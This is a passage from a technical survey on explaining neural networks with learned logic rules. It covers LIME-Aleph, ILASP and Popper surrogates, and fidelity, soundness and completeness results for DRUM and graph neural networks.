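The choice of inputs and predicates can determine what ILP finds. The network from the first section, which checks only whether a SMILES string ends in CO, accepts one string for ethanol and rejects the other. This inconsistency stays hidden unless the inputs include both strings. Even then, no rule about atoms and bonds can match both answers, because the strings describe the same molecule. ILP could find the network's real criterion only if someone supplied a predicate for how a string ends, and they would have to suspect the fault already to do that.

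Some surrogates cover everything a model does, and others only what it does near one input. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define both in the same way. Take a model f, a region A of possible inputs and a set of rules T. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T reproduces f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is. Then T explains f on A if

- L(T, f, A) is at most ε above the lowest error that any candidate can achieve on A, and
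- Ω(T) is at most κ,

where ε is a tolerance and κ a limit on complexity. For a global explanation, A contains every input that matters for the task. For a local explanation, it contains only the inputs within some distance r of the case in question.

The condition on error is relative, so the least bad set of rules passes even if every available set imitates the model badly. For example, some rule about atoms would pass for the network that reads strings, despite imitating it badly. Users therefore need to see the fidelity score along with the rules.

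### Swapping the parts of a picture

LIME is a widely used method for explaining a model's individual decisions. As Shakerin (2019) describes in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, it makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs, giving more importance to copies close to the original. The features with the largest weights form the explanation. For a picture, the features are regions, and the result is a heat map.

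Heat maps don't show how the parts of an image relate to each other. *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024) gives the example of a broken thigh bone. A fracture in the middle of the bone may need only a cast and some months of rest, while one in the neck may require an artificial joint. A heat map can mark the fracture as important, but it can't show that the diagnosis depended on where the fracture was relative to the rest of the bone.

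Rabold and co-workers built LIME-Aleph to add the missing relations. Suppose a classifier accepts a picture of a red block on top of a blue one. LIME-Aleph explains the answer as follows:

1. LIME finds the regions that matter most, here the two blocks.
2. A program describes these regions and their relations as facts, such as `red(b1)`, `blue(b2)` and `on(b1, b2)`.
3. The program makes new pictures by swapping parts that stand in some relation, so that the blue block is now on top.
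4. The classifier labels the new pictures. Those it accepts become positive examples and the others negative ones.
5. Aleph learns a rule that separates the two groups.

If the classifier rejects the swapped picture, the rule could be

```
accepted(P) :- contains(P, X), red(X), contains(P, Y), blue(Y), on(X, Y).
```

If the classifier accepts both pictures, Aleph can drop the colours and keep only the condition that one block is on another. The heat map might mark the same two blocks in both cases.

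The altered pictures show what happens when a relation changes, so the explanation does more than describe one image. But a swap can change other things too. If the classifier actually responds to brightness near the top of the picture, moving the red block may change that as well, and Aleph would still express the difference through `on` because it has no predicate for brightness. An earlier version of the method changed Aleph's scoring to account for each picture's similarity to the original, but this was meant to keep the explanation local, which is a different problem.

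### Predicates from inside the network

LIME-Aleph takes the colours and positions from the picture, but a variant in Rabold's dissertation takes its predicates from the network's inner layers. An image network processes a picture layer by layer, and the activity in one layer may show where an eye or a nose is. People label such parts in a set of pictures, and a small detector learns to locate them from the layer's activity. The rest is much the same as in LIME-Aleph. The detected parts and their positions become facts, the network's answers become labels, and Aleph learns the rules.

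One of the test domains consists of faces with the features in their normal places or jumbled as in a Picasso painting. An explanation there could be

```
face(P) :- contains(P, X), eye(X), contains(P, Y), nose(Y),
           contains(P, Z), mouth(Z), above(X, Y), above(Y, Z).
```

The predicates now correspond to information present in the network, which brings the surrogate closer to the model. This correspondence does not prove that the network bases its answer on that information, since later layers can ignore what an earlier layer carries. The method needs access to the network's internals, whereas LIME-Aleph needs only its answers. Someone also has to label the concepts, although Rabold later reduced this work by generalising from a small set of annotated pictures.

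### From many local explanations to one program

LIME explains one case at a time, but a collection of its explanations can help build a global set of rules. Rule learners like those FOLD extends add one condition at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment, so they can end up with more rules than the data require. Shakerin used a statistical model to guide the search.

The resulting program, LIME-FOLD, runs LIME on every training case and keeps only the features that LIME marks as important for that case. For one heart patient, these features include high cholesterol and a certain type of chest pain. FOLD then learns its rules and exceptions from the reduced table. A later program, SHAP-FOLD, uses SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features. It then uses a data-mining algorithm to find groups of cases in which the same feature values are responsible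 for the prediction, and learns one rule for each group.

On the census income data, Aleph produced nearly 130 rules, while LIME-FOLD produced only six and had better accuracy, precision and recall. These scores measure how well the rules predict incomes, not how often they agree with the statistical model, so the result is better evidence that LIME-FOLD learns good rules than that it explains the model.

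### Explaining a network that predicts tastes

Fossemò and colleagues applied the full method to neural networks and measured fidelity directly. They asked 54 people to rank 21 recipes each from a popular Italian cooking website. This gave 210 pairs of recipes per person, each labeled with the preferred recipe, or "uncertain" if the person's rankings left the order open. They trained a separate network for each person, and the networks averaged 82.7% accuracy on unseen pairs. The ILASP experiments covered the ten people with the most accurate networks.

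ILASP described each network by weak constraints, which raise or lower the cost of a recipe. The recipe with the lower cost wins. Every constraint has a priority level, and a level matters only when two recipes tie on all the levels above it. In words, a typical result was:

```
level 5:  dairy counts against a first course
level 4:  stewing counts against a recipe
level 3:  difficulty counts in its favour
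level 2:  meat counts in its favour
level 1:  vegetables count in its favour
```

If two recipes contain no dairy and involve no stewing, this person's network should rank the more difficult one higher, however much meat the easier one contains.

For the global test, Fossemò and colleagues drew random pairs, labelled them with the network's answers, and checked the learned constraints on 105 further pairs. ILASP became very slow as the number of pairs grew, so they also tried two shortcuts based on principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of features that capture most of the variation in the data. One used the analysis only to select 15 of the 48 original features, and the other replaced the features with ten of the combinations.

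| Training pairs | All features | 15 selected features | 10 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 66.6% in 72 seconds | 68.2% in 64 seconds | 70.2% in 5 seconds |
| 105 | 71.6% in 1.7 hours | 73.7% in 16 minutes | 72.4% in 13 seconds |
| 190 | 65.0% in 6.2 hours | 65.8% in 1.9 hours | 69.3% in 25 seconds |

The percentages are fidelity scores. Even the best surrogate disagreed with its network on about a quarter of the pairs. Its recall was only 47%, which suggests that it reproduced some of the three possible answers poorly. Fidelity also fell when the number of training pairs rose from 105 to 190. Fossemò and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the larger sample resembled the networks' own training data less. The combinations saved the most time, but someone has to translate them back into ingredients, and the translated constraints mostly matched people's stated tastes less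 well.

The local test produced much higher numbers. For each of 100 pairs, the program added random noise to the two recipes to create similar pairs, labelled those with the network's answers, and learned constraints for that neighbourhood alone. With 105 training pairs and the 15 selected features, the results were:

| Size of the noise | Fidelity | Recall | Mean number of constraints | Agreement with the survey |
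|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 36.6% | 2.57 | 62.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 67.0% | 1.43 | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 66.1% | 1.06 | 58.8% |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 68.4% | 1.00 | 58.1% |

The last column compares the learned constraints with constraints on the same features that follow the person's own survey ratings.

A fidelity of 98% is less impressive than it looks. When the noise is tiny, more than 90% of the pairs in a neighbourhood may have the same label, and a single constraint is enough to reproduce it. Each local explanation was also tested on only one pair, the one at the centre of its neighbourhood. Agreement with the survey was highest at a noise level of 0.1 and declined as the noise shrank further, so the narrowest explanations, which fitted the network best, were the least accurate about the person.

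In 5–10% of cases, ILASP returned no constraints, and the table leaves these out. Most of these were cases where the network predicted "uncertain" for nearly every neighbouring pair. With no constraints, all recipes rank equally, which amounts to predicting "uncertain". That prediction would often be correct, but the user gets no reason for it.

Local explanations are also slow to produce in large numbers. At a noise level of 0.1 and with 190 training pairs, one explanation took about 400 seconds, so explaining 105 pairs would take nearly 12 hours. Producing a single global set of constraints for all of them took 1.9 hours.

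### Describing what trained agents do

A reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly, and its behaviour changes as it learns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* uses learned logic rules to describe this behaviour at successive stages of training. Its examples are a car crossing an intersection, two warehouse robots that fetch shelves together, and a game in which two defenders try to keep an adversary away from a landmark.

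At each recorded step, the situation becomes a list of facts. ILASP looks for rules that derive the action the agent took and none of the actions it could have taken instead. One rule for a warehouse robot, with plainer names, is

```
forward :- carrying_nothing, wanted_shelf(north, D), D <= 1.
```

The robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Four measures then describe the rules.

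The **activation rate** of an action is how often the rules derive it when the agent takes it. If a robot picked up a shelf 50 times and the rules derive `load` in 40 of those situations, the rate is 80%. For the car, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for keeping a steady speed, which it did in many different situations. For the warehouse robots, the rate for all the rules together rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training. Loading accounted for much of the rise, while the rates for movements hardly changed. A robot can replace a right turn with three left turns, but it has only one way to pick up a shelf. In the game, the adversary's rates for moving up and down fell to zero because it almost stopped making those moves.

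Even at the end of training, the rules did not derive most of the warehouse robots' actions. The activation rate also does not count false alarms, so a rule that derived `load` in every situation would score 100%, although it would be useless for describing when the robot loads.

**Feature coverage** is the share of the conditions in the rules that use a given feature. One robot's four rules for moving forward contain eight conditions, not counting comparisons between numbers: four about what the robot is carrying (50%), two about wanted shelves (25%) and two about the other robot (25%). The car's rules mostly used the distance to other vehicles and whether a vehicle was crossing, and rarely used whether one was in the same lane or directly ahead. In the warehouse, the coverage of wanted shelves rose during training. In the game, an opponent's position mattered most for some moves.

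Coverage counts mentions, but a feature can be mentioned often without making much difference. A further test changed the values of one feature at random and recalculated the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate dropped most for the robot's load and for wanted shelves, and least for the position of the other robot. Because the recorded actions stay the same, the test shows which features the rules depend on, but not which ones the robot's network depends on.

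**Syntactic distance** compares the wording of two sets of rules for the same action. It is 1 − s/t, where s is the number of rule bodies the sets share and t is the number of distinct bodies across both sets. Two rules count as completely different even if the only difference is that one has `D <= 1` where the other has `D <= 2`. **Semantic distance** applies the same formula to the conclusions the two sets derive from the same situation, then averages the result over many situations. Counting only actions, if one set derives `faster` and the other derives both `faster` and `idle`, the distance for that situation is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

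For the car, the distances in wording and in meaning between earlier rules and the final ones both shrank slowly, but the semantic distance shrank more steadily. Small changes in wording persisted but had little effect on behaviour. The two warehouse robots' rules remained different in wording, but their semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. In the game, the two defenders' rules differed nearly as much from each other as from the adversary's, perhaps because each defender guarded a different landmark. The distances kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off, so agents' behaviour can change even when their rewards are stable.

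All four measures describe the surrogate, and they describe the agent only as far as the surrogate matches it. When the rules derive less than a third of two robots' actions, part of the distance between the robots may come from what ILASP missed.

### Checking a language model's steps

Rules learned from a model's answers can also correct the model. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) does this for questions about family relations. A language model reads a story and must work out how two people are related, through a chain of up to ten relations. It writes down its steps before it answers.

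Popper first learns a table of facts about how relations combine, such as `compose(father, sister, aunt)`, which means that a father's sister is an aunt. Its positive examples come from steps that led to correct answers, and its negative examples come from steps that led to wrong answers. Chen and Ma then checked the table against a correct one and added any missing entries.

Suppose the model later writes that Anna is the sister of Ben's father and therefore Ben's grandmother. The program looks up the two relations in the table, replaces "grandmother" with "aunt", deletes all the later steps, and has the model write them again. The program repeats this until it finds no more errors. If the table has no entry for a step, the program leaves that step alone.

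Chen and Ma compared this with two alternatives on about 3,000 stories. In one, the model answers without help. In the other, the model only extracts the facts from the story, and a program combines them using the table. These are the percentages of correct answers on the longest chains, with eight to ten relations:

| Model | Model alone | Model extracts facts, program combines them | Model's steps with repairs |
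|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 19.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 14.4 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 18.7 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 75.1 |

Repairs helped every model. The program that combined extracted facts did about as well on the shortest chains, but extraction errors hurt it more on long chains. For Claude, the difference between the two methods on long chains was smaller than the variation between test runs.

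The checks also showed that the small models often combined two relations incorrectly in their written steps. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, at least three quarters of the errors came from reading a relation in the wrong direction, such as using "Mildred is Gerald's daughter" where the chain required "Gerald is Mildred's father."

None of this shows how the models reach their answers. The table contains the rules of kinship, which would be the same for any model. We also can't tell how much Popper contributed, because of the additions from the correct table. The error types describe only the text a model writes. Chen and Ma point out that such text can be a rationalisation after the fact, and that their method works only if the written steps influence the final answer. The higher scores suggest that corrected steps do influence it, but they don't show that the original steps caused the original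 answer.

### Why explain one model with another?

In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019) argue that prediction and explanation are different tasks and need not be done by the same model. They point to earlier work on skilled people, who perform many tasks without being able to state how. Programs learned rules from what these people did, and the rules served as an explanation of the skill, although nobody supposed that the people were following those rules. By the same reasoning, a neural network can make the predictions and a logical model can explain them. Srinivasan and colleagues add that using two models instead of one readable model is worthwhile only if the network predicts well and the logical model explains well.

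They also reduced the gap between the two models by using the same features in both. Their networks classify chemical compounds from up to several thousand true-or-false features defined in logic, such as whether a molecule has a seven-member ring connected to a lactone ring. To explain one prediction, the program collects the training compounds that differ from the compound in at most five features and records the network's prediction for each. It then searches for the combination of features that best reproduces these predictions. If there are ten such compounds and the network puts six in the class, a rule that covers five of those six and one of the other four matches the network's predictions for 5 + 3 compounds. Its fidelity is therefore (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

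Mean fidelity on seven datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, with explanations of one to three conditions. But the neighbourhoods were small, averaging 3 to 19 compounds. When compounds could differ in up to ten features, the neighbourhoods grew to between 20 and 83 compounds and fidelity fell to between 0.83 and 0.97. The network for one dataset on cancer-causing chemicals was not very accurate, yet its explanations had a fidelity of 0.99 in the smaller neighbourhoods.

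A surrogate may give reasons that the model never used. This can easily happen when several rules fit the model's predictions equally well, as Srinivasan and colleagues often found. They asked a chemist to rank the predicates by relevance and used the ranking to break ties. The ranking affected the choice of explanation in about 80% of cases on two datasets, in 24% to 38% on four others, and in none on the seventh, where all predicates had the same rank. In the affected cases, the network's predictions alone did not determine the explanation. The ranking makes a chemically sensible explanation more likely, but a network may well have relied on something that a chemist would consider irrelevant. The tie-break would then favour the wrong rule, and a reader looking for faults in the network would miss this one.

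One reply is that a local rule has to describe only a small part of the model's behavior. For a single compound, most of the network's features are false, and in one example an explanation with five conditions replaced about 400 true features. The chemist could tell the compound's class from those five. Building rules from the same features the network uses also prevents the failure in the SMILES example, where the rules could not express what the network responded to. These measures rule out some false reasons, but several rules built from the same features can still fit, as the ties show.

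More queries can settle some of the remaining cases. Two rules that agree on a small neighbourhood may disagree on a compound outside it, and running the network on that compound shows which rule fails to match it. LIME-Aleph's swapped blocks work the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues used only real compounds from the training data, because an artificial combination of features may not correspond to any possible molecule. This keeps the explanations realistic but limits the experiments available for telling one reason from another.

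Whether the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour can use a rule that matches it, even if the model works differently inside. An auditor can build a surrogate without the training data or access to the network's internals, which Fossemò and colleagues see as useful for finding bias. But a person refused a loan wants to know the actual reason, and a rule that merely fits similar cases may not provide it.

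In some cases, a readable model could have made the predictions itself. Fossemò and colleagues trained ILASP directly on people's choices, without a network in between, and its best version predicted 77.5% of the held-out pairs correctly. The networks averaged 82.7%, but that figure covers all 54 people, while ILASP's covers only the ten with the best networks. ILASP took about 43 hours to learn these constraints, but if the constraints were used to make the predictions, they would be the actual reasons for those predictions.

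## Do extracted rules match the model they are said to explain?

Rules extracted from a neural network, or fitted to its answers, may disagree with the network. The usual check is fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Rules can have high fidelity without explaining the network's decisions.

### Why a high fidelity score is not enough

Suppose a network screens 1,000 molecules for a rare property and predicts that 950 of them lack it. An empty set of rules never derives the property, so it is equivalent to predicting that every molecule lacks it. Its fidelity is 95%, although it explains none of the network's 50 positive predictions.

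One remedy is to give the rarer answer more weight. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divide the total weight of the inputs on which the rules and the network agree by the total weight of all inputs. If the network answers "no" on 950 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and "yes" on 50 inputs, each with a weight of 19, both groups have a total weight of 950. An empty set of rules, which always answers "no", then scores only 50%.

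Even a weighted score covers only the tested inputs, so the rules and the network may agree on every molecule in the test set and disagree on the next one. Anyone using the rules to show that a system meets a legal requirement has to exclude that possibility.

### Soundness and completeness

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, use a stricter standard that covers every possible dataset. A dataset D is a finite list of facts. Write M(D) for the facts that the model predicts from D, and R(D) for the facts that the rules derive from it. Then the rules are

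- sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D,
- complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, and
- faithful if they are both, so that R(D) = M(D) for every D.

An empty rule set is sound for every model because it derives nothing, but it is complete only for a model that never predicts anything.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of failure with a model that suggests diagnoses. It receives five facts:

```
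has_symptom(alice, fever).      indicative_of(fever, flu).
contact(alice, bob).            indicative_of(fever, tuberculosis).
diagnose(bob, flu).
```

The model predicts that Alice has flu. Suppose the extracted rules include this one:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- has_symptom(X, Z), indicative_of(Z, Y).
```

The rule derives flu, but it also derives tuberculosis, which the model does not predict. It is therefore unsound, and a doctor who relied on it would misjudge what the model does with a fever. If the extracted rules did not derive flu at all, they would be incomplete, and the doctor would have no explanation for the prediction. A rule that avoids both problems here is

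```
diagnose(X, Y) :- has_symptom(X, Z1), indicative_of(Z1, Y),
                  contact(X, Z2), diagnose(Z2, Y).
```

It explains the diagnosis by Alice's fever together with her contact with a flu patient.

A single dataset can disprove soundness or completeness, but testing cannot prove either, because there are infinitely many datasets. Establishing them requires a proof about how the model computes its answers.

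### How DRUM counts paths

Researchers have such proofs for two systems that learn chain rules from knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts that each link two things. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) introduced the first, Neural-LP, in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) developed the idea further in *DRUM*.

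They represent each relation as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every entity. Multiplying by a matrix follows the relation one step. Suppose Alice has had contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu:

1. Start with a vector that has a 1 for Alice and a 0 for everything else.
2. Multiply it by the matrix for `contact`. Bob and Carol now have a 1 each.
3. Multiply the result by the matrix for `diagnose`. Flu receives 1 from Bob and 1 from Carol, which makes 2.

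The result is the number of paths that lead from Alice through a contact to flu.

DRUM has to learn which relations to follow, so at each step it uses a weighted mixture of all of them. For a predicate h and a starting entity s, it computes

vₛ · Σᵢ Πⱼ ( Σₖ aₕ(i, j, k) · Mₖ ).

Here vₛ is the starting vector, Mₖ is the matrix of relation k, and the numbers aₕ(i, j, k) are the learned weights. The inner sum combines the relations, the product chains the steps, and the outer sum adds up several sub-models. The list of relations includes each relation read backwards and one that links every entity to itself. This last relation lets DRUM leave a step unused. DRUM predicts h(s, t) if the entry for t is above a threshold β.

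DRUM can store different rules in separate sub-models. For example, an uncle is either the brother of a parent or the husband of an aunt. To learn both rules, a single sub-model would need weight on `brother` and `husband` in the first step and on `parent` and `aunt` in the second. Multiplying these weights also gives "husband of a parent", which would label fathers as uncles. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that a single sub-model always has this problem when it learns two rules of the maximum length that differ in more than one condition.

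A rule's score is the product of the weights along its chain, summed over all sub-models. Rules that score above an extraction threshold γ go on the list.

### Why ordinary rules cannot match DRUM

Wang and colleagues describe a DRUM model with one sub-model that gives weight 1 to `contact` in the first step, weight 1 to `diagnose` in the second, and no weight to anything else. Its threshold β is 1.5. Since the score is the number of Alice's contacts who have flu, the model predicts flu for her only if there are at least two. The extracted rule is

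```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y).
```

This rule applies whenever there is at least one such contact, so it is unsound. Raising γ to 1.5 removes the rule but leaves no rule to explain the model's predictions.

No better set of rules exists in Datalog, a logic language whose basic form has neither negation nor a way to require that two variables differ. If a Datalog program derives Alice's flu from the facts about Bob and Carol, it also derives it from the facts about Bob alone. Each fact about Carol has a counterpart about Bob, so every condition in the derivation still holds when Bob replaces Carol. The model does not make this diagnosis from Bob alone, so any Datalog program that is complete for this model must be unsound.

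Wang and colleagues prove two general results:

- If γ is at least as high as β, the extracted rules are sound. For some models, any lower γ makes them unsound.
- For some DRUM models, no Datalog program is faithful.

Two years earlier, *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* had shown that the rules extracted from Neural-LP can also be both unsound and incomplete.

Besides counting, another obstacle is that DRUM adds up the weights of different chains. Suppose each contact who has a disease adds 0.4 to Alice's score for that disease, each symptom that indicates it adds 0.7, and β is 1. If Alice has a fever, which indicates both flu and tuberculosis, and one contact with flu, she scores 1.1 for flu and 0.7 for tuberculosis, so the model predicts only flu. If γ is 1, extraction finds no rule, since neither chain reaches 1 alone. If γ is 0.5, it finds the rule about symptoms, which also predicts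 tuberculosis. Datalog could express the correct rule with both conditions, but the extraction method considers only single chains.

On 12 datasets, Wang and colleagues extracted rules with γ equal to β, which guarantees soundness, but the rules derived less than 7% of the facts that the models predicted.

### Rules that can count

Adding inequalities to Datalog solves the problem. The model that requires two sick contacts is equivalent to

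```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, A), contact(X, B), A \= B,
                  diagnose(A, Y), diagnose(B, Y).
```

In principle, a DRUM score can depend on any number of paths, but the rules need to count only up to a limit. A chain with weight w exceeds the threshold by itself after ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 matches, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example with weights 0.4 and 0.7, three sick contacts are enough, and so are two symptoms. The extraction algorithm goes through all combinations up to these limits and keeps those with a total above β. Leaving out redundant ones, that gives three rules for flu:

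- at least three contacts with flu (3 × 0.4 = 1.2),
- at least two symptoms that indicate flu (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), or
- at least one of each (0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1).

Wang and colleagues prove that this algorithm produces a faithful program for every DRUM model. The difficulty is the number of combinations it has to check. With 12 family relations, which DRUM can follow in either direction, there are 600 chains of one or two steps. Even if the algorithm never has to count beyond two for any chain, it has about 10²⁸² combinations to check.

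One way around this is to require completeness only on a given dataset. A second algorithm traces the paths behind each of the model's predictions on that dataset and turns them into a rule. The resulting rules are sound on every dataset and derive all the model's predictions on the given one.

The other way is to simplify the model. SMDRUM adds up only the strongest path from each sub-model, so it no longer counts how many paths there are. MMDRUM uses only the single strongest path overall. In the example, SMDRUM still gives Alice a score of 1.1 for a fever and one sick contact, but only 0.4 for three sick contacts. MMDRUM gives her 0.7 for a fever and one sick contact, which is below the threshold.

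A faithful program for MMDRUM is easy to find, since it consists of all chain rules with a score above β. But the model cannot learn a rule with two separate conditions on the same pair, such as "X is a citizen of Y if X was born in Y and lives in Y".

Wang and colleagues compared the systems on predicting missing facts about entities that did not appear in training. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the four versions of each of the three larger knowledge graphs:

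| System | Freebase | NELL | WordNet | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | 53.9 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 89.4 |
| SMDRUM | 52.7 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 90.1 |
| MMDRUM | 52.7 | 60.6 | 56.7 | 93.1 |
| Neural-LP | 50.8 | 57.5 | 23.3 | 93.8 |

The restrictions lower the score by about one point on Freebase, and MMDRUM loses ten points on WordNet. MMDRUM's low average on NELL comes from one version, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. On family relations, the simplest DRUM variant did best of the three. Extraction took less than three minutes in every case for MMDRUM and for DRUM on a fixed dataset. SMDRUM still has too many combinations for a complete extraction.

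Faithful rules can be hard to read. Wang and colleagues warn that their rules may contain many conditions, and some of the rules extracted from SMDRUM include redundant ones. For example, one rule concludes that X is Y's sister if X is the sister of a sister of Y and is also the sister of someone whose brother is Y, although either half would be enough.

### What human judges cannot detect

Before these results, researchers often judged extracted rules by reading them. Sadeghian and colleagues gave two computer science students ranked lists of rules from DRUM and Neural-LP without telling them which system produced which. The students marked the first rule in each list that they considered wrong. For "sister", DRUM's list had 10 correct rules before the first error and Neural-LP's had 3. For "father", the numbers were 5 and 2, and for "uncle", both lists had 6.

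This test shows whether the rules are true of families, but not whether they describe the model, because the students never saw the model's predictions. Under one of Neural-LP's top rules, B is A's son whenever B is A's brother. If the model gives weight to that pattern, an explanation should include the rule even though it is false. A list of sensible rules may hide the model's faults, especially if the rules account for only a small part of its predictions.

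### Accurate graph networks without a single sound rule

Graph neural networks are more common than DRUM and further from logic. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every entity from the entity's previous numbers and those of its neighbours. R-GCN, a version widely used for knowledge graphs, multiplies the neighbours' numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Some of these weights are usually negative, so a new fact can cancel a prediction, which cannot happen with Datalog rules without negation.

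Suppose a network scores `contagious(X)` as 1 if X has flu, minus 0.1 for each vaccinated contact, and predicts that X is contagious if the score is at least 0.5. The rule "X is contagious if X has flu" matches the network for everyone with up to five vaccinated contacts, but a sixth lowers the score of someone with flu to 0.4. Every other Datalog rule for `contagious` fails in the same way, because adding enough vaccinated contacts to any case the rule covers brings the score below 0.5 while the rule still applies.

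Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, call an output of this kind unbounded and prove that no Datalog rule for it can be sound. They then looked for unbounded outputs in trained networks. To make the task easy, they applied known rules to WordNet and Freebase and trained networks to predict the conclusions. On one WordNet dataset, most positive examples followed from rules of the form "if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y)". R-GCN reached an accuracy of 99.66%, but all its outputs were unbounded, so it had learned no sound rules. The result was the same on the other five datasets of this type and on three standard benchmarks.

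Soundness may be too strict a requirement. The counterexamples may need very many artificial neighbours, and a rule that fails only on such data could still usefully explain everyday predictions. Morris and colleagues plan to study relaxed definitions. But the case for relaxing soundness holds only if someone knows which data the network will receive, and accuracy on a test set does not show how close ordinary cases come to the point where the rule fails.

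### Training networks to have sound rules

Morris and colleagues also trained networks whose negative weights they set to zero after every training step. New facts can then only raise a score, so the network is monotonic, and there is a simple test for soundness:

1. Replace the variables in the rule with made-up names.
2. Give the network a dataset that contains only the conditions of the rule.
3. Check whether it predicts the conclusion.
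4. Repeat this for every way in which some of the variables could stand for the same entity.

If the network predicts the rule's conclusion in each of these few tests, the rule is sound on all datasets. This is because any dataset to which the rule applies contains one of the tested datasets, possibly with different names, and its additional facts cannot lower the score.

On the WordNet dataset where R-GCN had no sound rules, the monotonic network was 99.67% accurate, and 98% of the rules behind the data were sound for it. But those data suited it well, whereas another dataset also included rules with exceptions, such as "if R(X, Y) and not S(Y, Z), then T(X, Y)", which a monotonic network cannot learn. For this case, Morris and colleagues tried a compromise that zeroes only the weights closest to zero, until a chosen share of the outputs is monotonic.

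| Training | Accuracy | Monotonic outputs | Exception-free rules behind the data that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% | 0% |
| More than 0% monotonic | 79.5% | 9% | 0% |
| More than 25% monotonic | 71.1% | 27% | 8% |
| More than 50% monotonic | 69.6% | 55% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 100% | 52% |

The first step lowers accuracy by almost ten points and makes none of the original rules sound. On the three standard benchmarks, however, the network without negative weights was more accurate than the ordinary one. On NELL it reached 91.9%, compared with 60.4%. Some of that difference may be due to the decision threshold, because the validation data had few examples useful for setting it.

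### A faithful rule can expose a limited model

The networks in that study could predict a link only between entities that already appeared together in some fact. Many systems avoid this limit with a scoring function, which uses the final numbers for two entities to calculate how likely a relation between them is. One such function, RESCAL, multiplies the two lists of numbers by a matrix for the relation.

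Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, show that RESCAL and many other scoring functions become monotonic if their weights cannot be negative. Distance-based functions such as TransE do not, because they subtract one entity's numbers from the other's. Morris and colleagues also prove that a faithful Datalog program always exists for monotonic networks that take the maximum over neighbours. They prove a similar result for networks that take the sum, but the rules include inequalities and the result covers fewer scoring functions.

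These programs have a peculiar form. The conditions on X and the conditions on Y never share a variable, because the network describes each entity separately before it compares them. Suppose this rule is sound for a network of the first type:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

Then a broader rule must be sound too, such as

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z1), parent(Z2, Y).
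```

This second rule makes everyone who has a child a grandparent of everyone who has a parent. The network cannot detect when the child and the parent are the same person. Some scoring functions add further limits. DistMult always gives R(a, b) and R(b, a) the same score, so a network that uses it and predicts that Anna is Ben's parent also predicts that Ben is Anna's parent.

The monotonic versions were typically about five percentage points less accurate on datasets built from known rules, but they often did better on the standard benchmarks. With RESCAL on Freebase, for example, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0%.

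However, having many sound rules is not a sign of quality, because nearly any rule is sound for a model that accepts nearly every fact. With a scoring function called NAM, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound on NELL, as were about 95% of the 186,592 rules with two conditions. The network accepted all the true facts in the test but also about 94% of the false ones.

### Averages and absurd rules

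Other networks average over an entity's neighbours. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied this type with non-negative weights. Such a network can predict a property exactly when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it. First-order logic cannot express "at least half", so some of these networks have no faithful program even in full first-order logic, which can express much more than Datalog.

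Averaging also limits which simple rules can be sound. If Alice's only contact has flu, the average over her contacts is 1, but it falls to 0.01 if she also has 99 healthy contacts. To be sound, the rule "X is at risk if X has a contact with flu" must hold in both cases and with any larger number of healthy contacts. Morris and Horrocks prove that it can be sound only if a much cruder rule is also sound, such as one that requires only some contact, healthy or not, or one that requires no contact. The same is true of a large class of rules without negation. In effect, these rules depend only on an entity's own properties and on whether it has any neighbours of a certain kind.

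The method can still explain each prediction soundly by describing the entity's full surroundings, as far as the network's layers reach, and adding that there are no further neighbours. On LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, these explanations had 25 conditions on average. Using a simpler sound rule wherever one existed, such as "research assistants are graduate students", brought the average down to 11.

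On average, two of the sound rules per network on LUBM and 29 on Freebase had no conditions. One of the LUBM rules concludes that everything is a publication. No links in LUBM point to publications, so the network cannot recognise one from its neighbours, and it learned to apply the label to everything. The network's accuracy on the test data was 91.5%. The rule describes the network correctly and is the most useful one on the list for anyone deciding whether to trust the network, though a human judge would have rejected it as an obvious mistake.

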